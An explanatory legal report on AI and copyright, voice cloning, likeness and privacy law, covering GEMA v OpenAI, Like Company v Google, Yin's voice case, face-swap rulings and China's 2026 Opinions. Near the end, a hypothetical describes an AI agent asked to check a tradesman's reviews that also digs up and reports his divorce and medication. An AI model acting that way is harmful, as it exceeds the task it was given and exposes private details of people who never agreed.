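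Web search was off, so ChatGPT could not have looked up the lyrics. The court compared ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics and decided that the passages were too long and complex to match by chance. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) contained the texts in a form that users could extract. It held that memorisation is itself a reproduction under copyright law.

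OpenAI argued that users were responsible because they had typed the prompts. The court disagreed, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run them, and the prompts were so simple that the models had determined the content of the answers. American copyright owners need to make the same argument about who made the copy. The argument may be weaker if a user pastes in the first verse and takes 30 messages to get the second, because that user has contributed much more to the result.

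Some answers mixed real lyrics with invented lines. GEMA also claimed that attributing these altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights, but Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed this claim. A few mistakes in the output do not prevent copyright infringement, however, if the protected text is still recognisable.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and their outputs. OpenAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and must disclose how extensively it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). The court refused OpenAI's request for a six-month grace period.

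This order is harder to comply with than the one in Guangzhou. OpenAI could block answers that match the nine lyrics, which is easier than recognising an image of Ultraman seen from behind, but a filter leaves the memorised text in the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the court recognised that removing training data from a finished model is difficult but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. The firm suggests rules restricting outputs, filters, licences and retraining. A licence may be cheapest for nine songs. For future models, a developer can remove duplicate texts before training, because models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in the training data.

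The Shanghai court in the Medusa case took the opposite view of memorisation, holding that copying was complete only when the model generated a similar picture. On that view, a filter that reliably blocked such pictures would be enough.

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025 (MME, 2026). The lower court has since ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company that generates music with AI. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court again found infringement in both the model and its outputs.

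In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty dropped its claim over generated pictures during the 2025 trial in London, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts at issue. Getty therefore already had most of what an injunction would have given it.

### *Like Company v. Google*

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, which concerns a chatbot that fetches protected text from the web. Neither memorisation nor blocked prompts would settle such a case. The Hungarian business Like Company, which runs free news sites funded by advertising, claims that Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly called Bard, infringed the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. A Budapest court referred the case in April 2025.

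The publisher's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when someone asked Gemini to summarise the article, the summary included the dimensions of a pool and objections from critics, neither of which was in the article.

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion. In his view, a chatbot can infringe the publisher's right when it:

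- gets around a paywall or another effective block to retrieve an article
- reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original

Repeating the facts is allowed, and Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe. The chatbot's mistakes arguably helped Google, since a summary full of invented details is a poor substitute for the article. But his opinion offers no general protection for paraphrase, and he rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles had implicitly agreed to this use.

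According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers the chatbot's provider responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

The part about measures closely follows the Court's 2021 judgment in *YouTube and Cyando*, which concerned videos and files uploaded by users. The Court expected a platform that knows of widespread infringement to use the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would use. If it applies the same standard to chatbots, EU copyright law will have a rule much like China's duty of care. A developer that knows of infringement and fails to act would then be liable in both the EU and China, though not contributorily liable in the US.

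The part about business models is less clear. Google could say that Gemini's business is answering questions and that copying is an occasional fault. A publisher could reply that a chatbot cannot summarise the news without retrieving articles. On that view, even excellent safeguards might not help. A better question would be whether the service depends on reproducing the articles' expression, because a chatbot can report the news without doing that.

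Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, proposes holding users, rather than providers, liable for infringing outputs. That is reasonable when a user tries to extract an article, but harsh when someone asks for the day's news and cannot tell whether the answer copies a journalist's wording.

Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court, whose judges are still deliberating. He advised them not to answer the questions about training.

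### Output safeguards in the EU's code of practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. The code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires developers of these models to have a copyright policy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

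In the copyright chapter, companies commit to using "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to keep their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also commit to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, alerting users to the prohibition in the documentation. Both commitments apply whether a company uses the model in its own app or supplies it to another company.

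The chapter also requires the company to give copyright owners a contact point and a way to complain about breaches of the chapter's commitments. The company must handle properly supported complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. The code includes two of the three precautions that the Guangzhou court expected, a warning to users and a complaint channel, and goes further by including a technical safeguard.

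The code does not define what counts as proportionate or set an acceptable failure rate. A large developer can probably afford to compare answers with a database of lyrics, while a start-up might rely on training its model to refuse requests for lyrics. The commitment on safeguards covers only content from training, so it would not apply to an article that Gemini retrieves while answering a question.

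Signing the code does not protect a company from copyright claims, because the commitments leave EU copyright law unchanged. A court could still find that a signatory's model produced infringing outputs despite its safeguards. The code is more likely to influence which safeguards a judge considers credible and effective, especially if the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's test.

### A request to draw Darth Vader

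Suppose a subscriber to an image service types "draw Darth Vader" and gets a near-perfect likeness. The company trained the model itself. It labels its pictures, forbids infringement in its terms, has a complaint form and has never used characters in its advertising, but it has no filter for them. Disney complains, and the company does nothing for a month.

In China, a court that followed the Guangzhou ruling would treat the company as a direct infringer and order it to stop. The labels, terms and complaint form would help the company resist damages for the period before the complaint, but the month of inaction would be strong evidence of fault. A court that treated the service more like a host would probably reach the same result for that month under the notice rule. Disney could also argue that Darth Vader is so famous that the company should have acted before Disney complained.

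In the United States, the ignored complaint would matter much less. The service has many lawful uses and the company did not encourage anyone to copy characters, so a contributory claim would probably fail under *Cox*. Disney would do better to argue that the company made the picture itself, or that it is vicariously liable because it profited from the subscriber and could have blocked the prompt. The company could raise fair use as a defense. If Disney won on direct infringement, the company would be liable even for the first picture, generated before it received any complaint.

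A Munich court would probably hold the company responsible for the first picture too, because the prompt was simple and the model supplied everything else. If the Court of Justice adopted Szpunar's test for copyright generally, the company would struggle to show that it had taken credible and effective measures, since it had no character filter and ignored the complaint.

The company would be in a much better position everywhere if it had blocked the name and checked finished pictures against reference images, but the subscriber got past both with a 200-word description of the helmet, cape and breathing apparatus. A Chinese court could find that the company had taken the technically possible precautions and owed no damages, though it might still order the company to block that description. In the US, the company would have a stronger argument that the subscriber had made the picture. The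 Munich court's reasons for blaming OpenAI would also be weaker, because the subscriber, not the model, would have supplied most of the design.

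## Voice cloning, digital likenesses and consent

Copyright protects a recording of a person's voice but not the voice itself, so a company can own every right in an audiobook and still have no right to clone the narrator's voice. A fictional character is different. Disney can license Darth Vader like any other property.

In China, the narrator would rely on personality rights. National Law Review translates the relevant articles of the Civil Code. Article 1018 defines a likeness as an external image by which others can identify a particular person. Article 1019 forbids making, using or publishing that image without the person's consent, unless the law provides otherwise. Article 1023 applies the same rules to voices, with any necessary changes.

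### How Yin's voice reached an app

Yin, a professional voice actor, discovered that other people's videos on several popular apps used Yin's voice. The voice came from a text-to-speech product, which reads aloud whatever a user types. Yin traced it back through five companies:

1. A media company had hired Yin to make a sound recording and owned the copyright in it.
2. It gave the audio to a software developer, under an agreement that let the developer use, copy and modify the data for commercial purposes.
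3. The developer built the text-to-speech product from that one recording and sold it on another company's cloud platform.
4. A purchasing company ordered the product for an app operator.
5. The app operator connected the product to its own service through a programming interface, without altering it.

Yin sued all five for 600,000 yuan. On 23 April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), and nobody appealed. The law firm Marks & Clerk calls the case China's first on AI voice infringement.

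| Company | Had to apologise | Had to pay damages |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | No | Yes, jointly with the developer |
| Software developer | Yes | Yes, jointly with the media company |
| Cloud platform | No | No |
| Purchasing company | No | No |
| App operator | Yes | No |

The media company did not have to apologise because Yin had asked for an apology only from the developer and the app operator. According to a case summary published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the operator did not know the product was unauthorised. It had paid a reasonable price and could reasonably assume that someone had obtained permission. It was therefore not at fault and owed no damages, but it had to apologise because it had still used Yin's voice without consent. The court would presumably also have ordered it to stop using the voice if the product had still been on sale.

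Official accounts differ on how many of the five companies infringed Yin's rights. According to the Supreme People's Court, all of them did. The Beijing Internet Court's own summary expressly attributes infringement only to the media company and the developer, and describes the other three as not at fault. The difference does not affect who paid, since damages depended on fault.

### Why the copyright licence was not enough

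The media company and the developer argued that they had permission. The court held that copyright in the recording did not include the right to let others use Yin's voice for AI, so the media company could not license that use, however broadly it worded the agreement.

This is reasonable because a clone can say things the actor never recorded. An actor who agrees to read a novel knows what the listener will hear, but a clone of the actor's voice can be used to advertise a casino, read out a political speech or replace the actor in their next job.

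The published summaries are less clear about why relying on a supplier excused the app operator but not the developer. This is probably because the developer knew it was turning one person's recording into a synthetic voice, so it had an obvious reason to ask whether that person had agreed. The app operator bought a finished product, two contracts further from the studio. The developer could also have checked more easily, because it dealt directly with the company that had hired Yin.

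### When a synthetic voice is recognisable

Yin still had to show that the voice in the app was recognisably Yin's. Under the court's test, a synthetic voice is recognisable if its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style lead the general public, or the public in a relevant field, to associate it with a particular person. Timbre is what makes two people sound different when they sing the same note. The court meant listeners who have heard the person many times or over a long period, so a stranger's failure to recognise Yin would prove little.

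The test was easy to meet in this case because the developer had used only Yin's voice, and the judges found the clone highly consistent with it.

Including "a relevant field" matters most to people who are not famous. Few people could name the narrator of a train announcement, but the producers who hire announcers, and who might buy the clone instead, might know the voice at once.

The same court applied a similarly modest standard to a picture in another case. A member of a photography chat group used AI to turn another member's profile photo into a cartoon figure in revealing clothes. The court held that the group could recognise the victim from the face shape, the pose and the surrounding conversation. But when a company replaced a video blogger's face with someone else's, the court rejected the likeness claim and decided the case on personal data grounds instead.

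Ruan Shenyu (2026), a law scholar at Renmin University, argues in *论人工智能时代肖像可识别性的判断标准*, an article on recognisable likenesses, that outcomes are unpredictable when judges weigh all the circumstances together. Ruan thinks the standard should vary with the interest at stake, which may be dignity, identity or money. This would help explain the two Beijing cases, since humiliation requires only that the victim's acquaintances recognise the picture, whereas a voice actor's commercial loss depends on whether clients recognise the voice.

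### The Chengdu ruling

In December 2024 a court in Chengdu rejected a claim that resembled Yin's. The claimant, a voice actor who worked in advertising, audiobooks and corporate videos, said that "Meng Shuai", a voice offered in an app, was a copy of his own. Marks & Clerk reports that he submitted four voiceprint reports, with similarity scores between 88.32% and 95.35%. The company submitted two, with scores of 65.36% and 63.46%.

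The company said it had created the voice from open-source or licensed data and had not cloned anyone. The judges listened to samples and heard similarities, but found that neither voice was distinctive enough for the general public to connect the app with the actor. They gave the voiceprint reports no weight and dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed.

The Chengdu actor lacked two advantages that Yin had. The developer in Yin's case had admitted using only Yin's voice, whereas the Chengdu company denied using the actor's, and the court did not make it disclose its training data. The Chengdu court also asked whether the general public would recognise the actor, not whether people in his industry would. The actor had to prove that he was recognisable, and not knowing how the company had trained its model counted against him.

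Marks & Clerk criticises the court for ignoring technical evidence of more than 90% similarity. The criticism is only partly right, because voiceprint scores are easy to misread. The software reduces each recording to a set of numbers and calculates how close the two sets are, so a score of 95% does not mean a 95% chance that both recordings come from the same person. A judge would need to know how often two strangers score that highly. If one man in 200 did, a city with a million men would have about 5,000 matches. The large gap between the two sides' figures also suggests that they used different methods or samples.

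The scores could not show whether listeners would recognise the actor. But they were a good reason to ask the company what it had trained on, and the court should have pursued that question. It is unclear whether the 2026 Opinions would have helped him. According to China Youth Daily, they require a developer that denies copyright infringement to produce evidence about its training data, but that rule does not mention voices.

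A listening test might have been better evidence that the voice was recognisable. The actor could have asked 40 producers who had worked with him to listen to Meng Shuai and seven other male voices, without telling them which voice was in dispute. If 30 had identified Meng Shuai as his, chance would have been a very poor explanation, since guessing would produce about five.

The court also said that the actor had to tolerate similar voices "within reasonable limits". Some tolerance is necessary, because nobody can own every deep, calm male voice. But the court did not define those limits, and the reason for tolerance disappears if the company did use his recordings, because the similarity would then not be a coincidence.

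A court would probably now prefer the Beijing test. The Supreme People's Court put Yin's case in national sets of typical cases in May and June 2025, and its account of the case includes recognition by "the public within a certain range". Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) also mentions the case as background to the 2026 Opinions.

### The AI companion built from a celebrity

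An earlier Beijing case concerned a company's phone app for tracking personal finances, where users had supplied the celebrity's identity. They could create an "AI companion", give it a name and picture, and choose its relationship to them, such as boyfriend, sister or mother. Many chose a well-known public figure surnamed He and uploaded his photographs.

He sued over the use of his name and likeness and the harm to his dignity. The company's natural defence was that users had made the character and it had merely provided the software. The Beijing Internet Court rejected this because of what the company had designed the app to do:

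- It classified the He companions by relationship and recommended them to other users.
- It invited users to "train" the character by uploading text, photographs and animated expressions, and had some users review what others uploaded.
- It sorted this material and sent users He's pictures and flirtatious lines to suit the conversation, so that they felt they were talking to him.

The court held that the company had organised and encouraged the creation of the character, and that its design choices directly produced the app's core function. It therefore treated the company as a content provider rather than a neutral technical service, and ordered it to apologise publicly and compensate He for economic loss and emotional harm. The company appealed but later withdrew the appeal. The Supreme People's Court included the case in a set of cases on personality rights. *SPC Releases Typical Cases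 on Protection of Personality Rights* (Yu, 2022) gives the date of the set as April 2022 and the number of cases as nine.

The last of the three features is the strongest evidence against the company. A photo-sharing site also stores and recommends pictures of celebrities, but it does not use them to play the celebrity. The invitation to train characters is more ambiguous, because users could train invented characters as well as ones based on real people.

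The reasoning applies easily to voice cloning. A service that lets people upload their own voice for private use looks fairly neutral. But a service that lists "most popular celebrity voices" on its front page, pays users who add new ones and supplies each voice with typical catchphrases has helped create the clones, even if its user agreement bans copying other people.

He's case also involved a harm that a false advertisement does not, because a user could put him in a pretend romantic relationship in private without anyone believing that he had agreed. The court treated this as an infringement of his general personality rights, which protect dignity and freedom. Regulators now deal with such services directly. The law firm Han Kun reports that in April 2026 five government departments issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction, in force from 15 July. The measures focus on services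 that offer continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China has also published draft rules on digital humans.

### Article 4 on faces, voices and the dead

Article 4 of the 2026 Opinions brings these rulings together. It covers four situations:

- **Faces and names.** A person can claim if someone, without consent, uses AI to process their name or likeness, generates a recognisable digital figure and uses or publishes it.
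- **Voices.** A person can claim if someone, without consent, uses their voice as training material and imitates it to generate a recognisable synthetic voice.
- **Reputation.** Anyone who makes a recognisable replica behave improperly or say false things is liable if this lowers the standing of the person copied or of somebody else.
- **The dead.** Close relatives can claim if someone makes or uses an unauthorised digital figure of a dead person and thereby harms the dead person's name, likeness or reputation.

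The first two rules do not apply where the law provides otherwise. The Civil Code allows some uses of a likeness without consent, including news reporting where the use is unavoidable and private study of images that are already public. A developer that sells voices is unlikely to qualify for either exception.

Unlike the rule on faces, the rule on voices does not require anyone to use or publish the result. It does require a recognisable synthetic voice, so *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test* (Bhatia, 2026) goes too far in concluding that using a voice as training material without consent is itself an infringement. If a company trains a speech-recognition system on 50,000 callers and the system only transcribes speech, no caller can claim under this part of Article 4. But if a developer has generated and tested a clone of an actor's voice, the actor can claim before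 the developer sells it.

The law leaves more room for private experiments with faces. Someone who generates a digital copy of a colleague and never shows it to anyone may still have "used" it, and Article 4 sets no threshold for use. The colleague could instead try to rely on Article 1019 of the Civil Code, which forbids making another person's likeness as well as using or publishing it.

The rule on the dead raises a different problem because the person copied can no longer consent. Suppose a daughter uses her late father's photographs and messages to make a video companion she talks to at home. Her brother finds it distressing and wants it deleted. Article 994 of the Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue, so both children have the same standing. Article 4 does not say whose authorisation the daughter needed. A court could ask whether the father had left instructions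 and whether the companion damages his name, likeness or reputation. A respectful companion that stays private probably does not damage any of these.

A company that sells such companions should do more than accept one relative's word. It could ask for proof of the relationship and any recorded wishes, and suspend the companion if another close relative objects. It should be particularly careful with voices. Neither Article 994 nor this part of Article 4 expressly mentions them, but both lists are open-ended, so a court could include a cloned voice.

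Enforcement will depend mostly on people finding the replicas. Bhatia cites a Rest of World report that ByteDance removed more than 85,000 videos with unauthorised AI faces or voices in 2026, and that the Guangzhou Internet Court heard roughly 700 AI face theft cases in three years. Victims who act quickly can also seek an urgent injunction.

### What a developer should check

None of these rulings sets out a procedure for obtaining consent, but together with the Civil Code they imply four checks for a company that wants to sell a synthetic voice:

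- It should confirm that the speaker personally agreed, because the copyright owner's permission is not enough.
- It should read what the speaker agreed to. The consent should mention synthetic speech and cover the planned uses, including sale to other companies.
- It should be able to withdraw the voice. Under Article 1022 of the Civil Code, either side can end a likeness licence with no fixed term by giving reasonable notice, and the same goes for a voice.
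- It should listen to the finished voice and check whether it resembles somebody who did not agree.

Article 1021 requires courts to resolve disputes about what a likeness licence means in the speaker's favour. An actor who agreed in 2019 to "all digital uses" could therefore argue that this meant only downloads and streaming. A developer that wants to use old recordings would be wise to ask for consent again.

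A service that clones voices from users' uploads needs a different procedure because it has no direct contact with the speaker. China's 2022 rules on deep synthesis require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain their separate consent. The prompt reminds honest users but does not stop a fraudster. A stronger check is to display a random sentence, have the speaker read it aloud within a minute and compare that reading with the uploaded sample. This would stop someone who has only a recording of an old interview with the victim, though a fraudster with another cloning tool might still pass.

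Courts have not required this test, but it is technically possible. A service that makes a convincing clone from a short sample creates an obvious risk of impersonation. The argument that a tick-box is enough gets weaker as the clone becomes more realistic and needs less audio.

### An impressionist

A developer hires an impressionist to record three hours of speech in the style of a famous film star. The impressionist signs a detailed consent form, and the finished voice sounds just like the star.

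The developer passes the first three checks and fails the fourth. The star's own voice was never in the training data, so the voice rule in Article 4 does not apply. The star could still rely directly on Article 1023 and the Beijing test, which depends on what listeners recognise. The claim should succeed if the developer wanted the star's voice and used the impressionist to avoid asking for it.

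In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court in California decided a similar case that did not involve AI. An advertising agency had asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a car commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The court held that it was wrongful to deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

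The result should be different if the developer recorded the impressionist's ordinary speaking voice and it happened to resemble the star's. Otherwise the star could stop someone else from earning a living with their natural voice. The Chengdu court's idea of tolerance makes sense here, as long as the developer does not advertise the resemblance.

### A blend of several voices

If a developer combines 20 actors' voices into one without asking them, the voice rule in Article 4 does not apply as long as nobody who knows the actors can recognise any of them in the result. The actors may still have claims over their recordings or personal data.

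The number of voices is a poor guide to whether an actor can be recognized, however. A blend that takes 80% of its sound from one actor and 20% from 19 others may sound like the first actor. A model trained on 20 people can often reproduce each voice separately if the user picks a speaker from a menu. The developer therefore has to test every voice the service can produce, and ideally ask people who know the actors to listen.

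Bhatia worries that an advertiser could blend a celebrity's face until it is unrecognisable and then identify the celebrity through a caption, logo or studio set. He thinks Article 4 would not cover this. But Article 4 also protects names, and in the chat-group case the Beijing court used the surrounding conversation to identify the victim. A judge could reasonably consider the caption and face together. Article 4 would leave a gap only if the advertisement hinted at the celebrity so vaguely that few viewers made the connection.

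### A licence bought from a reseller

Suppose a reseller offers a developer 500 hours of recordings from 60 speakers, with a contract promising that it has "all necessary rights". That promise would not replace the speakers' consent, because the developer in Yin's case had a broad agreement with the copyright owner and was still at fault. The buyer should ask for each speaker's consent form, contact a sample of the speakers and leave out anyone whose form does not mention synthetic speech. The contract may let the buyer recover its losses from the reseller later.

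An app company that buys one finished voice is closer to the app operator in Yin's case. It can rely more on its supplier if the price is normal and nothing suggests a problem. It should not ignore warning signs such as a price far below the market rate, a supplier that will not name the speaker, or a voice that staff recognise.

The Beijing Internet Court held a bookseller jointly liable for a promotional video it had not made. A livestreamer had promoted the seller's parenting books with footage of a well-known education expert and an AI copy of the expert's voice. The court held the seller liable because it had commissioned the promotion, could review the video under the platform's rules and should have asked whether the expert had agreed. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* translates the court's account of the case.

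The seller had more reason to ask about consent than Yin's app operator did. A buyer of a stock voice might assume that an unknown actor had been paid, but a shop would normally know if a famous expert had endorsed its books. A complaint from Yin would also have removed the app operator's excuse for continuing to use the voice.

### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Two American voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, brought a similar case in New York. They had sold recordings to anonymous buyers through Fiverr, a website for freelance work. According to their complaint, one buyer told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research, and another told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. They allege that the buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company, which then sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

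In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. US copyright in a sound recording does not prevent someone from making a new recording that imitates it, so it gives a voice actor little protection against a clone. But he let claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer-protection and civil rights laws proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

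New York's civil rights law is the closest equivalent of the Chinese rules. It forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Under this law, as in the Beijing court's ruling, permission to use a recording does not include permission to clone the speaker's voice, but the law is harsher on innocent buyers. Claimants have to show that the defendant knowingly broke the law if they want punitive damages, but not for ordinary damages. The app operator in Yin's case might therefore have owed ordinary damages in New York, even though it had reasonably trusted its supplier.

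### The Berlin ruling on a dubbing voice

A Berlin court went further than the Beijing court against someone who had only used a cloned voice. Manfred Lehmann is the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber used an AI-generated imitation of Lehmann's voice in two videos that mocked politicians and promoted the YouTuber's online shop. The YouTuber argued that he had obtained the synthetic voice lawfully from a software provider.

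On 20 August 2025 the Berlin Regional Court II ruled for Lehmann. The court saw no important difference between a human imitation and an AI one, and held that viewers would associate the voice with him. The videos' satirical content did not justify using it, because the YouTuber could have made the same points in another voice.

The court awarded Lehmann €4,000, the fee it calculated he could have charged for the two videos. Because he was claiming what the YouTuber had saved by not paying for a licence, he did not have to prove that the YouTuber was careless. The YouTuber was not excused by having paid the software provider. In Yin's case, the app operator only had to apologise. The German approach is fairer to the actor, since the user benefited from the voice whether or not he was careful. But it leaves a small customer paying for a mistake that the developer could have prevented more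 easily.

### Replica laws in the United States and Europe

US states have begun to write specific rules for digital replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. It also applies to companies that supply a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. That would cover a tool that produces only one singer's voice, but probably not a general text-to-speech service.

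California law focuses on consent. Since January 2025, a contract term that lets a digital replica replace work a performer would otherwise have done in person has been unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically. The rule does not apply if a lawyer or union represented the performer. New York has a similar rule. If Yin had personally signed away "all digital uses" without advice, these laws might have allowed a direct challenge to the clause. Chinese courts reach much the same result by interpreting unclear likeness licences in the speaker's favour.

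California also requires consent from the estate for many commercial replicas of dead celebrities. Article 4 protects ordinary people too, but it is narrower in that relatives have to show harm to the dead person's name, likeness or reputation.

The EU has no common right to one's voice or likeness, and disclosing a deepfake, as the AI Act requires, does not make it lawful. Victims therefore depend on data-protection law and on national rules such as the German personality right. In 2025 Italy made it a crime to distribute deceptive AI replicas without consent if they cause unjust harm. Denmark's government proposed that year to add a right to copyright law that would let people have realistic imitations of their face or voice taken down. The right would last for 50 years after death.

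## Privacy and personal information in training and use

A company can avoid infringing someone's likeness and still break Chinese law by misusing the information in a picture or video. The Civil Code has separate rules for likeness, privacy and personal information, and one photograph can involve all three.

Likeness depends on whether others can recognise the person. Privacy, under Article 1032, covers an undisturbed private life and the spaces, activities and information that a person does not want others to know about. Personal information is a wider category, which Article 1034 defines as recorded information that can identify a particular person, alone or combined with other information. The phone number that a plumber paints on a van is not private, but it is personal information, and a company that collects it must follow the rules on personal information. A diagnosis in the plumber's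 medical file is both private and personal information, so courts apply the privacy rules first.

### Presumed fault

Personal information is the only one of the three interests for which the law presumes fault. Under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a handler that infringes someone's rights in their personal information and causes damage must pay compensation unless it proves it was not at fault. A handler is whoever decides why and how to process the information. That normally includes a developer that chooses its own training data, but not a data centre that only stores files on the developer's instructions. The law does not apply to individuals who process information for personal or family reasons.

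The claimant still has to prove the infringement, the damage and the causal link. The presumption does not help a blogger who suspects that a model was trained on her posts if she cannot show that the developer collected them.

Zhang Xinbao (2024), in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, would let a company rebut the presumption by proving that it met the regulators' requirements. Companies would then know clearly what they had to prove, but a developer can complete every filing and still train on a website full of leaked medical records.

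### The Beijing face-swap cases

On 20 June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled against the operator of a face-swapping app in two cases. The court's collection of AI cases describes one of them, brought by Liao, a blogger with a large following who made short videos in a historical Chinese style. The operator turned a series of these videos into templates without Liao's permission and charged users a membership fee to unlock all the face-swapping functions.

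The templates kept Liao's make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements, lighting and camera cuts but showed someone else's face, so the court rejected the likeness claim. It said a likeness centres on the face, though it can include a distinctive body part, voice or movement. Make-up and costumes can be separated from the person wearing them, and ordinary viewers would recognise the new face, not Liao.

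The personal information claim succeeded because of how the operator made the templates. It collected videos of Liao's face, and software then blended features from a still photograph with some of the facial features and expressions in the video. The court held that this involved collecting, using and analysing Liao's personal information, and the operator had no consent. The operator argued that another company supplied the face-swapping technology, but Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that this did not protect it. That outcome is right, because the operator had chosen the videos and decided how to use them.

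The operator infringed Liao's rights through the process that removed Liao's face, which looks odd at first. On the same reasoning, a news site that blurs a bystander's face also processes facial information, but it does so to protect the bystander, while the app sold Liao's performance. If the operator had hired an actor to copy the costume and routine, it would not have needed Liao's facial information. Liao might then have had a copyright claim, but the court left claims over the creative work in the videos to whoever owned those rights.

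The court's summary does not specify what form of consent the operator needed. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, biometric information is sensitive, and a handler generally needs separate consent to process it. Separate consent is specific to that use, so a general clause in a user agreement is not enough. A company that makes templates should therefore tell the performer that it will process their face, replace it and sell the result. Liao did not agree to the sale of the videos as templates by publishing them for people to watch.

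The operator had to apologise and pay compensation for emotional harm. *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (Cao, 2024) reports a payment of 3,500 yuan ($482) over the two women's claims. The article calls this a fine, but the cases were civil.

### Using AI to expose a private individual

Article 5 of the 2026 Opinions deals with people who use AI for doxxing (finding and exposing someone's private details), which Chinese internet users call "opening the box".

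Suppose a man wants to find a woman who has blocked him. He gives an AI assistant her running routes, a photograph taken from her balcony and a selfie in which her child wears a school badge, all of which are public. The assistant uses them to work out her address, which is not public.

Under Article 5, the man infringes her privacy if he set out to pry and used AI to track or analyse public information about her, and if he then did any of the following:

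- obtained private information
- leaked or published it
- used what he found to disturb her private life

He is therefore liable as soon as he obtains the address, even if he never posts it or goes there. This is sensible because the woman may be in danger before anyone publishes anything.

The requirement of intent protects a lawyer who uses the same tool to trace a missing heir. It is less suited to AI agents that run searches the user didn't request. If someone asks an agent to check a tradesman's reviews and it also reports his divorce and his medication, the user did not intend to pry, so the tradesman would have to rely on the general rules on privacy and personal information.

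Article 5 also covers the use of AI to film, watch or listen in on someone's private spaces or activities. This infringes privacy unless the person expressly agrees or the law allows it, and the claimant need not show an intention to pry.

The article does not set out the provider's duties. Article 7 requires a provider to act after a complaint about generated content that infringes privacy, but the woman is unlikely to know about the conversation in time to complain. Ordinary fault liability therefore matters more here. A provider can foresee that people will ask for a stranger's home address, and it can train the model to refuse while still giving out the address of a shop. Refusing only requests that contain the word "address" would be inadequate, because the man could ask which building has that view.

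### Training on public information

Article 6 deals with developers that train models on personal information. Training generally does not infringe a person's rights if:

- the person published the information, or someone else lawfully made it public
- the developer processes it within a reasonable scope
- the person has not expressly refused

If the processing has a significant effect on the person's rights and interests, the developer must obtain consent as the law requires.

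The rule applies existing law to AI. Article 1036 of the Civil Code already allowed reasonable use of lawfully published information. *论我国民法典中的个人信息合理使用制度* (Cheng Xiao, 2020) describes reasonable use as a limit on the individual's rights. Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets similar conditions. According to People's Court Daily, judges had found "reasonable scope" hard to apply, and a member of the adjudication committee wanted clearer rules that would make AI companies and courts more careful with personal information.

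Under Article 6, judges consider whether the processing is necessary and appropriate for what the model does. They also consider the type of information, its sensitivity and its possible effect on the person, as well as where the person published it and what uses the person could reasonably have expected.

The right to refuse is weaker than it sounds. Wang Wanqing (2026) points out in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径* that people struggle to control how their data is used in machine learning, and proposes that developers disclose their training data once a product is on the market. Disclosure would help people who know where to find it, but by then the model has already been trained on their data. Article 6 does not specify whether someone can refuse after training, or whether the developer would then have to retrain the model or only filter its answers. At a minimum, it seems the developer should leave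 that person's data out of the next model.

The exception covers only information that was lawfully made public, so a developer cannot use it to justify training on a stolen customer database or on what users type into a private chat. The developer would need consent or another legal ground.

The face-swap cases are a limited guide to how Article 6 applies to language models, because they concerned one performer's videos rather than a model trained on text about millions of people. In the Nanjing case, a model invented a conviction for a real lawyer, but the courts treated this as an injury to reputation. Examples show more clearly how Article 6 applies to a language model.

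### An architect's profile

An architect's firm publishes her name, photograph, degree, past projects and work email address. A developer copies the page, along with billions of others, to train a general language model.

This is probably within a reasonable scope. The information is not sensitive, she expects strangers to read it, and architects' names are of some use in a model that answers questions about buildings. The developer has less reason to keep her email address, since a model doesn't need contact details to learn how people write. Removing email addresses automatically takes little effort and would be good evidence of care.

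Whether the developer should ask for consent to use a profile could depend on the purpose. If the developer used the profile to train a tool that predicts which employees are likely to resign, the profile's owner could be denied a promotion because of the prediction. That would be a significant effect, so the developer should ask for her consent even though the whole profile is public.

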